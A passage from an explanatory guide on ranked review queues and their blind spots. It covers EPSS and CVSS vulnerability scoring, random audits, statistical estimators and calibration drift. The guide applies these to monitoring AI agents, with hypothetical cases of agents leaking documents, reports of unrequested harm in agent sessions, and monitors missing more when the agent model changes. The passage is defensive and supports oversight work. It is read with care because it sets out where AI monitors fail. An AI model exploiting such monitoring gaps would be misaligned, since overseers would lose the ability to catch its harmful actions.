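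### What EPSS's sensors miss

EPSS learns only from the attacks that its partners' sensors detect. The sensors need a written signature to detect an attack, and their location also limits what they detect. Jacobs and colleagues say that most are on the public edge of networks, so they are better at detecting attacks that arrive over a network than attacks that start on the computer itself or need physical access. They are also poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices, cars and industrial control systems.

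The training data record each of these missed attacks as no attack. The model's inputs include the software's vendor and whether an attack works over a network, so its scores can reflect gaps in sensor coverage rather than what attackers do. If the sensors rarely cover hospital pumps, the model may learn to give low scores to flaws in products from the companies that make them. The developers' accuracy tests would not reveal the mistake, because they use the same sensors to determine which predictions came true. A low score for a pump flaw would count as correct even if attackers were using the flaw in 50 hospitals where the sensors missed it.

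EPSS is still better placed than the company with the review queue, because a low score does not stop the sensors from recording attacks on a flaw. A feedback loop would form only if EPSS scores influenced what the sensors could detect, for example if security companies wrote detection signatures for high-scoring flaws first. Jacobs and colleagues think their data plausibly represent mass attacks on the internet, but a hospital or factory has less reason to trust a low score for its specialised equipment.

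### Sessions that nobody flagged

Anthropic's comparison of manually approved and auto mode Claude Code sessions has a similar gap. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so it didn't measure harm in unflagged sessions.

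Harm in the unflagged sessions could reverse the result. If there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, with 1,000 of each flagged, the flagged sessions would include 63 harmful ones under manual approval and 24 in auto mode. If 0.05% of the unflagged manual sessions and 0.1% of the unflagged auto mode sessions were also harmful, the totals would be about 113 and 123, making auto mode slightly worse. These rates are invented, but they are consistent with the published percentages.

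The percentages also depend on how readily the safety systems flag each kind of session. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions that were harmful would fall even if auto mode were no safer. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence for auto mode because it did not depend on what the safety systems flagged.

Anthropic could fill the gap by applying the same model-based grading to a random sample of all sessions. Distinguishing a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% would usually take about 47,000 sessions of each kind. That is too many for people to read, but a model could grade them and people could check the ones it rated severe.

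### Random audits

The main remedy is a random audit, in which people review a random sample of the items the ranking left out. Of the company's 99,000 unread actions, 40, or about 0.04%, are harmful, so if the company adds 100 random reviews a day, it will find a harmful action about once every 25 days.

A long run of clean reviews can put a limit on the harm rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of n clean reviews in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a handy approximation:

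clean reviews needed for 95% confidence ≈ 3 / harm rate to rule out

To show that the rate of harmful actions is below 0.04%, the company needs about 7,500 reviews that find no harmful actions, or 75 days of audits. It is unlikely to get that result, because at the true rate 7,500 reviews will include about three harmful actions. The company would have an 80% chance of finding none only if there were about three harmful actions a day among the 99,000, instead of 40.

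An audit that finds some harm still gives an estimate, though a rough one:

| Audit | Harmful actions found | Estimated harmful actions unread per day | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 days, 7,500 reviews | 3 | 40 | 8 to 116 |
| One year, 36,500 reviews | 15 | 41 | 23 to 67 |

After 75 days, the company could say only that its coverage was between 34% and 88%. After a year, the range would narrow to 47–72%.

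These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they see. If they recognise half, the company needs twice as many clean reviews to support the same claim. People also tend to miss a larger share of harmful actions when those actions are rare, and they are extremely rare in a random audit. The company can reduce this problem by mixing unmarked audit items into the ordinary queue.

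### Weighting what the audit finds

To combine audit results with the ordinary queue, an analyst can use the inverse-probability estimator, also called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It counts each harmful item according to how likely the company was to select it:

estimated total harm = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over all harmful items found

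The company always reviews its top 1,000 actions, so each harmful one there counts as 1. Any other action has a 100 in 99,000 chance of being audited, so each harmful one the audit finds counts as 990. On most days the estimate is 60. About one day in 25, the audit finds a harmful action and the estimate jumps to 1,050. The average is 100, which is correct, but a single day's estimate is useless.

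Random selection also meets the conditions for an exact estimate of an algorithm's performance. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), selection must depend only on recorded facts, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labelled. If the people who select cases use information that the records lack, an analyst may be able to establish only a range for the algorithm's performance.

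Stratified sampling makes the estimate steadier. The company divides the unread actions into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. A rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 sets each group's share of the sample in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it, which is √(r(1 − r)) for a group with harm rate r. If the next 9,000 actions on the company's list include 30 harmful ones and the remaining 90,000 include 10, the rule gives about 35 of the 100 daily reviews to the first group and 65 to the second.

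With this split, the random error of the estimate falls by about a quarter, and the audit finds a harmful action every eight days instead of every 25. The company has to guess the harm rates before it starts, and a bad guess reduces the gain. It must also keep sampling the lowest-scoring group, because a new kind of harm would end up there.

An operator that can't audit can at least train the score more cautiously. Valdrighi and colleagues set upper and lower limits on the chance of each outcome among unlabelled cases, then retrain against an approximation of the worst case within those limits. In their lending simulations, this performed almost as well as training with every label. But their guarantee weakens as the unlabelled share grows and the limits widen. With 99% of its actions unread, the company would need very narrow limits, which would be hard to justify without an audit.

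### Random audits at the US tax authority

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has combined targeted and random audits for decades. Its operational audits select tax returns that look wrong, while its National Research Program draws a random sample, stratified by characteristics such as income and self-employment, and examines those returns almost line by line.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that random tax audits also provide the training data for a scoring formula that helps choose operational audits. The results of operational audits do not feed back into the formula. A type of evasion that the formula rates too low can therefore still appear in its training data, so the formula can learn to rate it higher.

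The IRS's random sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors. An AI model now helps select the returns. For 2021, 1,500 came from a draw in which every return had a chance, and the other 2,500 from returns where the model expected a large correction. The sample once included more than 2,500 returns claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500 a year. To make up for the smaller samples, the IRS is looking at ways to add operational audit results to its estimates. Unless it corrects for how it chose those returns, this will bring back the bias that the random sample avoids.

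Random selection doesn't help with problems that examiners overlook. The IRS adjusts statistically for differences in what its examiners detect, which raises its estimate of tax lost to under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Nearly half of the final figure is therefore tax that no examiner found. The adjustment may still be too low, because it can't account for evasion that every examiner misses. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as the usual examiners, and the two groups generally identified different problems.

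Without random audits, an agency may not notice how much its selection misses. GAO found that the IRS judged one of its selection systems mainly by how many audits led to no change. That measure covers only the returns the system picked, so it reflects the system's efficiency but not how many noncompliant returns it missed.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both recover tax and measure evasion. They used returns from 2006 to 2014 that the research programme had already examined. Each year, competing methods chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and then estimated the average error across all of them:

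| Method | Tax found | Bias in the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest amounts plus some random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive sampling groups tax returns by predicted amount and draws more often from the high groups, but gives every return some chance of selection. It then weights each result by the inverse of that chance. The first three methods found similar amounts of tax, with overlapping confidence intervals, so keeping some randomness gave up little tax.

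Adaptive sampling gave an unbiased estimate, but also the noisiest one. Counting both bias and random error, it was typically off by about 31%, compared with about 19% for the purely targeted method. An agency that needed a figure for only one year might therefore get closer with the targeted method, despite its bias. Over many years, though, random errors tend to cancel out while a consistent bias remains, and the agency can't measure that bias without random data.

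The test conditions were easier for the purely targeted method than ordinary use would be. The method started with two years of random audits and chose from a pool that was itself a random sample, so its data were more varied.

### Reports from outside the queue

Customers, employees and security alarms can reveal harm in actions that nobody reviewed. Their reports help most when they don't depend on how the action scored. The operator can check whether each reported action's score would have sent it to a reviewer. OpenAI did a version of this and found that its monitor had flagged everything its staff reported, but the strength of such a result depends on the number of reports. Even 20 matches out of 20 would be consistent with a monitor that missed up to 14% of such cases.

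With two separate sources, an operator can also estimate how much harm neither one found. Ecologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. The same calculation works for harmful actions:

estimated total = (found by reviewers × found by reports) / found by both

Over a month, the company's reviewers find 1,800 harmful actions. Suppose customers report 50, and reviewers had already found 30 of those, or 60%. If reviewers also found 60% of all harmful actions, the total is 1,800 / 0.6, or 3,000, which matches the true figure. With only 50 reports, the 95% interval for this estimate runs from about 2,500 to 3,900.

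The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a customer is equally likely to report a harmful action whether or not a reviewer found it. If reviewers and customers both notice mainly conspicuous harm, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. With 45 matches out of 50, it would fall to 2,000 and miss a third of the harm. But if reviewers stop harmful actions before customers feel the effects, customers will report mostly the ones that reviewers missed, and the estimate will be too high. With 10 matches, it would rise to 9,000.

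The company should therefore compare sources only for harms that could have appeared in both, such as those that reviewers found after the action was complete. Even then, reviewers and customers may both miss silent data leaks, and the estimate will leave those out. A random audit at least gives a reviewer a chance to find such a leak.

### Spending labels where the AI is least reliable

An operator can get more from its human labels by combining them with AI predictions. In prediction-powered inference, a model predicts the outcome for every item, people label a random sample, and the analyst uses the average gap between the predictions and labels in that sample to correct the model's overall estimate. If the model's errors are consistent, a few labels are enough to correct for them.

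Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide a labelling budget among many tasks when the AI is more reliable on some than on others. They define a task's difficulty as the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. Tan and colleagues use much the same idea to choose which aspects of a scientific paper a person should judge. Ye and colleagues then extend Neyman's rule:

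labels for a task ∝ √(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

Nobody knows each task's difficulty in advance, so the method estimates it as labels come in. It assigns each new label to the task where it might reduce error the most for its cost, allowing for more uncertainty in tasks with few labels so far. On a survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If all questions are equally important and cost the same to label, the hardest should get about three times as many labels as the easiest. The method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 4.5% fewer labels on the survey and up to 22.7% fewer on synthetic data.

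The method is designed to estimate averages accurately, not to catch harmful items. It could help the company divide its audits among emails, payments and database changes, but it is hard to learn which tasks are difficult when harm is rare. If one email in 1,000 leaks data, 100 random audits of emails have a 90% chance of finding no leaks. Emails would then look like an easy task that needs few further audits. The method's allowance for uncertainty offers some protection, and the company could add more by setting a minimum number of audits for each kind of action.

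### What an audit costs

If the review budget is fixed, the company has to give up reviews at the bottom of its ranked queue to run an audit. If harm becomes steadily rarer down the list, reviewers find between one and six harmful actions a day in the last 100 reviews in the queue, but only one every 25 days in 100 random reviews a day. Over a 75-day audit, the company would miss roughly 90 to 450 harmful actions it would otherwise have reviewed, and find about three through the random reviews.

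Random audits are much less wasteful for the IRS than random reviews are for the company, because errors on tax returns are common. In Henderson and colleagues' test, purely random audits found 29% as much tax as purely targeted ones. At the company, an average review from the ranked queue is about 150 times as likely to find harm as a random review.

Apart from any deterrent effect, only what the company does with the results can therefore make an audit worthwhile. Suppose one of the three discoveries is an agent forwarding documents to an outside address. Staff search the logs, find that such forwarding accounts for ten of the 40 harmful actions missed each day, and write a rule that sends these cases to reviewers. If the rule pushes few other harmful actions out of review, the company needs between nine and 45 days to recover what it gave up to run the audit. If staff only block the one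 action they found, the company never recovers it.

A smaller audit costs less but can detect only large failures. With 20 random reviews a day, the company would find a harmful action about every four months. A month in which reviewers found none would show only that there were probably fewer than about 500 harmful actions a day among the 99,000. That could still be worth knowing if a single fault, such as a bad update to the agents' instructions, could affect thousands of actions at once without raising their scores.

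## When the score stops meaning what it did

A company that fits a risk score in January and still uses it in June assumes that June's actions resemble January's. If they don't, an action scored 20% may no longer have a 20% chance of being harmful, and the most dangerous actions may no longer rank first. Calibration drift means that the predicted probabilities match how often harm occurs less closely over time.

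### Three kinds of drift

Statisticians separate drift by what has changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the standard names:

| Drift | What changes | Example | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability shift | Harm becomes more or less common, but harmful and harmless items each look as they did before | A disease outbreak, when the same symptoms mean a higher chance of disease | The order survives |
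| Covariate shift | The mix of items changes, but each kind of item is as risky as before | Agents that mostly edited code start making payments | The order can fail |
| Concept shift | Items with the same features become more or less risky | Emailing outside addresses was usually a mistake until the company let agents answer customers | The order fails |

A perfect score would stay accurate under covariate shift because it would give the right probability for every kind of item. Real scores are rough guesses for items that were rare in the training data. Inaccurate scores for payments do little damage when one action in 2,000 is a payment, but when half of the actions are payments, they can fill the review queue with harmless payments or keep harmful ones out.

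### Correcting for a new harm rate

When only the harm rate has changed, a company can correct the score with simple arithmetic. Suppose that 1% of its 100,000 actions were harmful when it fitted the score, and that 100 actions scored 0.20, of which 20 were harmful and 80 harmless. The harm rate then falls to 0.2%, with every kind of harmful action becoming five times rarer. Among another 100,000 actions, about four harmful and 81 harmless ones would score 0.20, so an action with that score now has about a 4.7% chance of being harmful.

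The general rule uses odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new harm rate / odds at the old harm rate)

A score of 0.20 has odds of 0.25. The harm rates have odds of 0.00200 and 0.0101, so the new odds are 0.25 × 0.198 = 0.0496. Converting back gives 0.0496 / 1.0496, or 0.047. Other scores change as follows:

| Score fitted at a 1% harm rate | Correct probability at 0.2% | Correct probability at 5% |
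|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 20% | 4.7% | 57% |
| 60% | 23% | 89% |
| 90% | 64% | 98% |

The correction multiplies all the odds by the same number, so it never changes the order of the actions. A team that reads the top 1,000 actions can therefore ignore it, but it matters to a team that reads everything above a fixed probability. After the fall to 0.2%, a team that reads every action scored above 20% would be reading some with a real risk of only 4.7%. The cutoff would have to rise to 56% on the old scale to match a real risk of 20% again.

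The correction does not fix a score that was already inaccurate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the logarithm of the odds stays the same size after the correction, although the error in the probability may grow or shrink. If the score of 20% should have been 25%, the corrected figure should be 6.2% instead of 4.7%. The correction works well when the original score is well calibrated. In a simulated example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), the uncorrected probabilities differed from the observed frequencies, and the corrected ones nearly matched them, even when the researchers had to estimate how much the rates had changed.

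Someone still has to find the new harm rate. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the old scores need recalibrating before they can be averaged over the new actions to estimate it. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. At a 1% harm rate, a flagged action has a 29% chance of being harmful and an unflagged one has a 0.2% chance. If the harm rate then falls to 0.2%, averaging those old probabilities over the new actions gives 0.82%, about four times the true rate.

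The share of actions flagged gives a better estimate:

harm rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The monitor now flags 2.156% of actions, so the estimate is 0.156 / 78, or 0.2%, which is correct. But if the false-alarm rate has risen unnoticed from 2% to 2.2%, the same formula gives 0.46%, even though the true rate is still 0.2%. When harm is this rare, a small change in how harmless actions look can affect the flag rate more than the harm does, so a random audit is a safer way to estimate the rate.

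### Why a full queue hides a rise in harm

The agents at the company described earlier carry out 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its reviewers read the 1,000 highest-scoring actions, which include 60 of the harmful ones. If harmful actions rose to 500 a day and looked the same as before, about 1,236 actions would score above the old cutoff, and 300 of them would be harmful.

If the queue has a fixed length, reviewers still receive 1,000 actions and finish on time. The number of harmful actions that nobody reads rises from 40 to at least 200, but a manager who tracks workload sees no change. At least 24% of the queue is now harmful, up from 6%, and a manager who sees that increase may wrongly conclude that the score has improved.

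If the queue has a fixed threshold, on the first day reviewers receive 236 more actions than they can read. The overflow is a nuisance, but it forces someone to ask what happened.

The company can get the same warning without the backlog by keeping the fixed-length queue for daily work and recording the share of all actions that score above a fixed reference level. If about 1,000 actions normally score above that level, chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 60. Real traffic also varies with the day of the week and the type of work being done, so the company should set its alarm limits from past counts.

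An overflow can occur without a rise in harm, for example when agents begin a new and harmless kind of work that resembles something dangerous. A steady count can also hide a new kind of harm, because harm that gets low scores leaves both queues unchanged.

### How security scores have aged

EPSS, a machine-learned score that forecasts attacks on software flaws, has a longer public record than most scores of how its accuracy changes as the model ages. Empirical Security, which trains the model, reported that version 3 lost a little accuracy gradually between March 2023 and March 2025, and still easily outperformed version 2 at the end. The company did not quantify the loss. Daily updates to each flaw's inputs probably helped, since only the learned link between inputs and attacks could go out of date.

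The input data can also go out of date. For version 4, the developers removed a handful of data sources that had stopped updating. When a feed of published attack code stops updating, the data look the same as if nobody had published any, so the model may lower its scores for no good reason. The developers also added mentions from hundreds of websites and began using details from the organisations that submit CVEs as a backup to NIST's analysis. That backup became more important a year later, when NIST began analysing only some CVEs.

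Version 4's broader definition of an attack brought the number of flaws with recorded attacks to about 12,000 a month, compared with nearly 8,000 in December 2022. It also changed the event that the score predicts, so a 10% score doesn't mean the same thing under version 4 as under version 3. A team that kept its old cutoff therefore had to check how many flaws it now selected.

For version 5, in June 2026, Empirical Security refined the calibration to match scores more closely to observed attacks. A falling harm rate may have been part of the reason. Random guessing scored 0.025 on version 5's test, which suggests that attackers were trying about 2.5% of flaws, down from roughly 4% in December 2022. If nothing else had changed, a score of 20% from the earlier period would have corresponded to about a 13% chance of attack. The comparison is rough because the definition of an attack changed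 in between. The announcement includes a figure for ranking but none for calibration, so users can't tell how far the old probabilities had drifted.

Rule-based scores change meaning too. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compared two versions of the CVSS severity scale on 113 security flaws. The average score was 6.37 under version 2 and 7.55 under version 3. Adding a constant to the old scores would not make the two versions match, because the median rose from 5.8 to 7.5 while the start of the top quarter fell from 9.0 to 8.8. Under version 3, a team fixing everything above 7 would have had more flaws to fix, but a team with a cutoff of 9 would probably have had fewer.

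A flaw's rank also moves during its first weeks. *Ties at the Top* (2026) compared priority lists drawn up seven and 30 days after flaws entered NIST's database. More flaws entered and left the CVSS lists, but flaws moved further in rank under EPSS. The CVSS lists may have had more turnover because CVSS gives many flaws the same high score, so a small revision can move a flaw across the cutoff. Most of the CVSS scores came from organisations other than NIST, and excluding those scores changed how many flaws on the lists later entered the government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

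Tod Beardsley of the security company runZero argues in *Not just the score* that a sudden jump in an EPSS score may be more interesting than its level, because something has just made an attack more likely. That is plausible when someone has published attack code, but runZero doesn't test the claim. Scores can also jump on the day a new version of EPSS replaces the old one, even though nothing has happened to the flaws.

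### AI-discovered flaws

The types of software flaws that people find have changed in 2026. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April, gives selected organisations an AI model to find flaws in their software, and other researchers do the same with AI agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing which types of flaws people find and how quickly flaws are found and exploited.

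Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). Of the flaws that AI had probably found, 50% let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium-risk, compared with 28% of the rest. It attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing their agents at critical infrastructure, and says public data undercount AI discoveries. Because the figures start in January, they don't isolate the effect of the models that appeared in April.

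A score trained to treat remote code execution as a sign of danger would rate many of these flaws highly, but so far attackers have not exploited them unusually often. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, in the security company VulnCheck's count for the first half of the year, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. If the two rates do turn out equal, scores based on older flaws will overrate the AI-found ones. The developers of EPSS could check for this by plotting its calibration separately for AI-found flaws.

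VulnCheck also found that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at about 200 in six months, while the number of new CVEs grew. If the number of new flaws doubles and the number exploited stays the same, the harm rate halves, and a score of 20% should fall to about 11%.

Attackers' methods may also be changing, which would be concept shift. Google counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, and attributed most of the growth to flaws that were already public. It suggested that attackers might be using AI to work out an attack from a vendor's patch. If so, the absence of published attack code is weaker evidence of low risk than it was when EPSS was trained. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days to 80. That is consistent with faster attacks, but a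 surge of new flaws would also shorten the median.

### Blending a calibrated score with other data

People can also spoil a score's calibration by adjusting it. Many security vendors raise or lower the EPSS score using their own data, such as whether a system is reachable from the internet. Empirical Security's *Risk Model Slop* argues that the result is no longer a probability, because nobody has retrained or recalibrated the combined score.

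If a vendor multiplies the EPSS score by 1.5 for every flaw on an exposed system, a flaw at 20% becomes 30%, and one at 80% becomes 120%, which is impossible. If 1,000 flaws score 20% and sensors record attempts on 200 of them, the vendor's adjusted score would have predicted 300. A company that multiplies the adjusted score by the cost of an attack will overestimate its losses by half. Vendors can also count the same evidence twice. EPSS already accounts for published attack code, so a product that adds points for it exaggerates its importance.

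The blended score may still put flaws in a better order for a particular customer. A flaw on a machine that no attacker can reach should rank low whatever its EPSS score, which is calculated without information about that machine. But the customer can no longer check the number against a published record or use it in a calculation. Empirical Security, which has a commercial interest in EPSS, proposes a model trained and calibrated on the organisation's own data, but few organisations see enough attacks to train one. A simpler solution is to keep the EPSS probability in one column and the local facts in another, and use both to decide what to fix.

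If a company's monitor gives an AI action a calibrated 5% chance of causing harm and someone adds ten points because the action is irreversible, the company can no longer use the total to estimate how many harmful actions it missed. It should record the probability and the potential damage separately and multiply them to rank the review queue.

### When the AI model changes

A software flaw keeps its features for years, but a company may replace the model behind its agents every few months. Each replacement can cause all three kinds of drift at once. The new model may make fewer mistakes, take on work the old one couldn't do, and present its remaining mistakes in the confident, well-organised prose that used to be a sign of good work.

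Some signals behind the score survive a change of model better than others. A fixed rule that matches a delete command still matches it. A probe must be retrained because the new model's activations are different. A model's stated confidence may become more or less accurate. A second model that reads transcripts can still be used, but nobody knows its error rates on the new agent until people have checked some of its verdicts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening. A monitor that worked on the old model may therefore miss more on the new one.

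There is some evidence that a learned ranking can outlast the data behind it. For HUMAINE, a collection of human ratings, people compared AI responses on four criteria, such as task performance and safety, and also chose an overall winner. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, predicted the winner by giving the four ratings equal weight. They then fitted a model to 18,674 of these predictions from an earlier release of the data, to learn which ones were likely to contradict the person's own choice. They tested it on 26,710 predictions from a later release. The table shows the share of contradictions that reviewers would have received:

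| Share of predictions reviewed | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking learned from the earlier release | 13% | 43% | 60% | 76% |
| Fixed ordering with no training | 6% | 32% | 57% | 74% |
| Random selection | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |

The fixed ordering started with predictions on which the four criteria disagreed, followed by those with the narrowest margins. The learned ranking caught twice as many contradictions as the fixed ordering with a 1% review budget and about a third more with 5%, but it was barely ahead at 10% and 20%. An operator who can review 10% or more of the output might therefore prefer the fixed ordering, which has no fitted weights to go out of date.

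Pan and colleagues also used the earlier release to set upper limits on the error rates of seven decision rules, and all seven stayed below their limits in the later release.

However, this was a mild test. Each release was a batch of ratings rather than a new AI model, and the inputs were human judgements. The relationship between how someone rates four criteria and which response they prefer is unlikely to change much between batches. The error rate was also similar, at 2.3% in the earlier release and 1.9% in the later one. A change of AI model could alter both the errors and the signals that reveal them. A closer test would fit a ranking to one model's actions and measure the ranking's coverage on the successor model's actions.

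### Checking and repairing the score

The basic check is a reliability plot, which compares predicted probabilities with observed rates of harm. The company needs a separate plot for each version of its agents' model. For example, among actions with a risk score of around 20%, 30% of the old model's might be harmful but only 10% of the new model's. If the company pooled equal numbers of each, the plot would show a 20% rate of harm, and the score would look perfect even though it was too low for the old model and too high for the new one.

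The company's ordinary reviews supply the data for the highest scores, because people read every action above the cutoff. Fifty actions scored around 20% are enough for a first check. If the score is still right, about ten of them will be harmful, and the chance of finding five or fewer is only about 5%. If the true rate has fallen to 4.7%, the chance of finding six or more is only about 3%. Reviewers' mistakes distort the plot, however. If they recognise 60% of harmful actions, a calibrated score of 20% will look like 12%. Below the cutoff, the company needs fresh labels from random audits.

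The pattern of errors in the plot helps to show which repair is needed:

| What the plot or audit reveals | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The odds in every group are wrong by the same factor | The harm rate has changed | Apply the odds correction |
| The factors differ, but higher-scoring groups still contain more harm | The score has become too confident or too cautious | Recalibrate on fresh random labels |
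| Higher-scoring groups no longer contain more harm, or coverage has fallen | The items or their link to harm has changed | Retrain the score |

To recalibrate, an analyst can fit a curve that converts old scores into new probabilities. A common choice has two settings:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The first setting, a, moves all the scores up or down together, as the odds correction does. The second, b, pulls extreme scores towards the middle if it is below 1 and spreads them out if it is above 1. As long as b is positive, neither setting changes the order of the scores, so adjusting them can't fix a bad ranking.

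The company should decide in advance what will trigger each check, such as a new model version or an unusual change in the share of actions above the reference score. Checks on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a quarter, catch slow decline like that of EPSS version 3. Before a new model takes over completely, the company can give it a small part of the work and have people review a larger random share of its actions.

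Retraining takes longer because it needs many examples of harm from the new model. If a new model arrives every three months and the company spends a month collecting those examples, it will rely on the old score for a third of the time the model is in use. The company can retrain sooner by combining old and new labels, as long as it tests the retrained score only on the new model's actions.

For a few weeks after retraining, the company can score the same actions with both the old and new models. If the number of high-risk actions jumps only under the new model, the scoring has changed. If it jumps under both, the agents' work has probably changed too.

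## Gaming the score

Scores can drift even when nobody tries to change them, but some people have reasons to try. A researcher whose payment depends on severity wants their report ranked high. A vendor with an embarrassing flaw wants the flaw ranked low, and a team whose AI agent keeps getting held up for review wants the agent's outputs ranked low. A manager with a target to meet can move the cutoff instead of changing the scores.

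### Reports that aim high

Bug bounty programmes pay outside researchers to report flaws, usually paying more for severe ones. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review* (2024) includes interviews with 17 open-source software maintainers who review such reports. Eleven had received reports that overstated severity, and seven said these reports described attackers who already had administrator privileges. One said that people would "check off all the maximums" to see if they could get it through. Six thought the reported severity was usually about right. The interviews don't establish how common overstatement is.

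Companies that use language models to score vulnerability reports may make exaggeration more effective. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 reports from the bounty platform Huntr and compared their CVSS scores with those that the vendor and the reporter had agreed on. With the best prompt, a model chose the right severity level for 49.6% of reports, while always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39%. Each combination of model and prompt scored between 45% and 91% of the reports too high. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports.

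The models often treated a possible attack as one the report had shown. One report described a flaw that let attackers overwrite files and mentioned that they could use it, for example, to plant login keys. The agreed score recorded no loss of confidentiality, but every model that gave a usable answer rated that loss High.

Most of the eight models date from 2024, but a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, made a similar mistake. Given a report that users could change an account's email address without a password, it inferred a full account takeover, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers separated the demonstrated effects from the reporter's claims, the score fell to 4.2. Human scorers differed even more, with published scores of 3.5 in the NVD and 8.1 on Huntr for the same flaw.

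Some triage teams rely on a reporter's reputation as a check. *From Reviewers’ Lens* (2025) found that reporters with higher reputations tended to get better outcomes in borderline cases. But people can game reputations too. In *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, described a careless AI-generated report from someone with an unusually high reputation on the platform HackerOne. About 7% of curl's bounty submissions were of this kind, and roughly the same share led to published flaws.

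### Flaws that someone wants ranked low

The curl project rates its own flaws Low, Medium, High or Critical and does not publish CVSS scores. In December 2024 it rated one flaw Low, but CISA gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.1, which is Critical. Stenberg asked for 5.3. About two and a half hours later, CISA changed the score to 3.4.

CISA had nothing to gain from the 9.1, so this looks like a mistake rather than gaming. But it shows why a software project might want low scores. *CVSS is dead to us* (Stenberg, 2025) explains that security scanners raise alarms above a set score, worried users then contact the project, and some companies have contracts that require them to deal with the alarms within a fixed number of days. The curl team discussed publishing fake scores to stop others from adding their own but decided that this would be close to lying, though another project might decide differently.

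Justified complaints can also bias scores. If maintainers challenge scores that are too high and nobody challenges those that are too low, the corrections will lower the average score.

Vendors that score their own flaws can game the score more directly. According to VulnCheck, Microsoft scored one of its flaws 7.5 and NIST scored it 9.1, and the database contained no explanation for the difference. But a low vendor score doesn't prove gaming, because outside scorers make mistakes too. VulnCheck also describes a flaw that NIST scored 9.8 but should have scored 7.2, because the attacker needed to log in first.

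Such disagreements are common. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared 44,180 flaws that both the NVD and the organisation issuing the CVE had scored. For 194 of 266 issuers, or 73%, the NVD and the issuer disagreed about the typical flaw on at least one of the eight CVSS metrics. The type of organisation affected how often they disagreed and in which direction, but the NVD and several issuers gave legitimate reasons for some differences. Vendors have plenty of room to skew their scores, but the disagreements aren't evidence that they do. Whatever the cause, a model trained on one organisation's scores can learn that organisation's habits. The study found that such a model's accuracy could fall by 40% on scores from another source.

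The NVD has audited issuers by rescoring a sample of the flaws they scored. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2025) covers 40 flaws, on which GitHub and NIST agreed on 245 of 320 answers, or 76.6%. On one flaw, GitHub's answers made an attack look harder than NIST's did in three ways. An issuer that reaches 95% agreement becomes a "Provider". The NVD then shows only the issuer's own score unless it selects the flaw for an audit, according to Debricked, a software security company. Less checking is a sensible reward for accuracy, but an issuer could score carefully only until it became a Provider. Continued audits would catch this, and they have mattered more since April 2026, when NIST stopped routinely adding a second score.

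### Moving the cutoff

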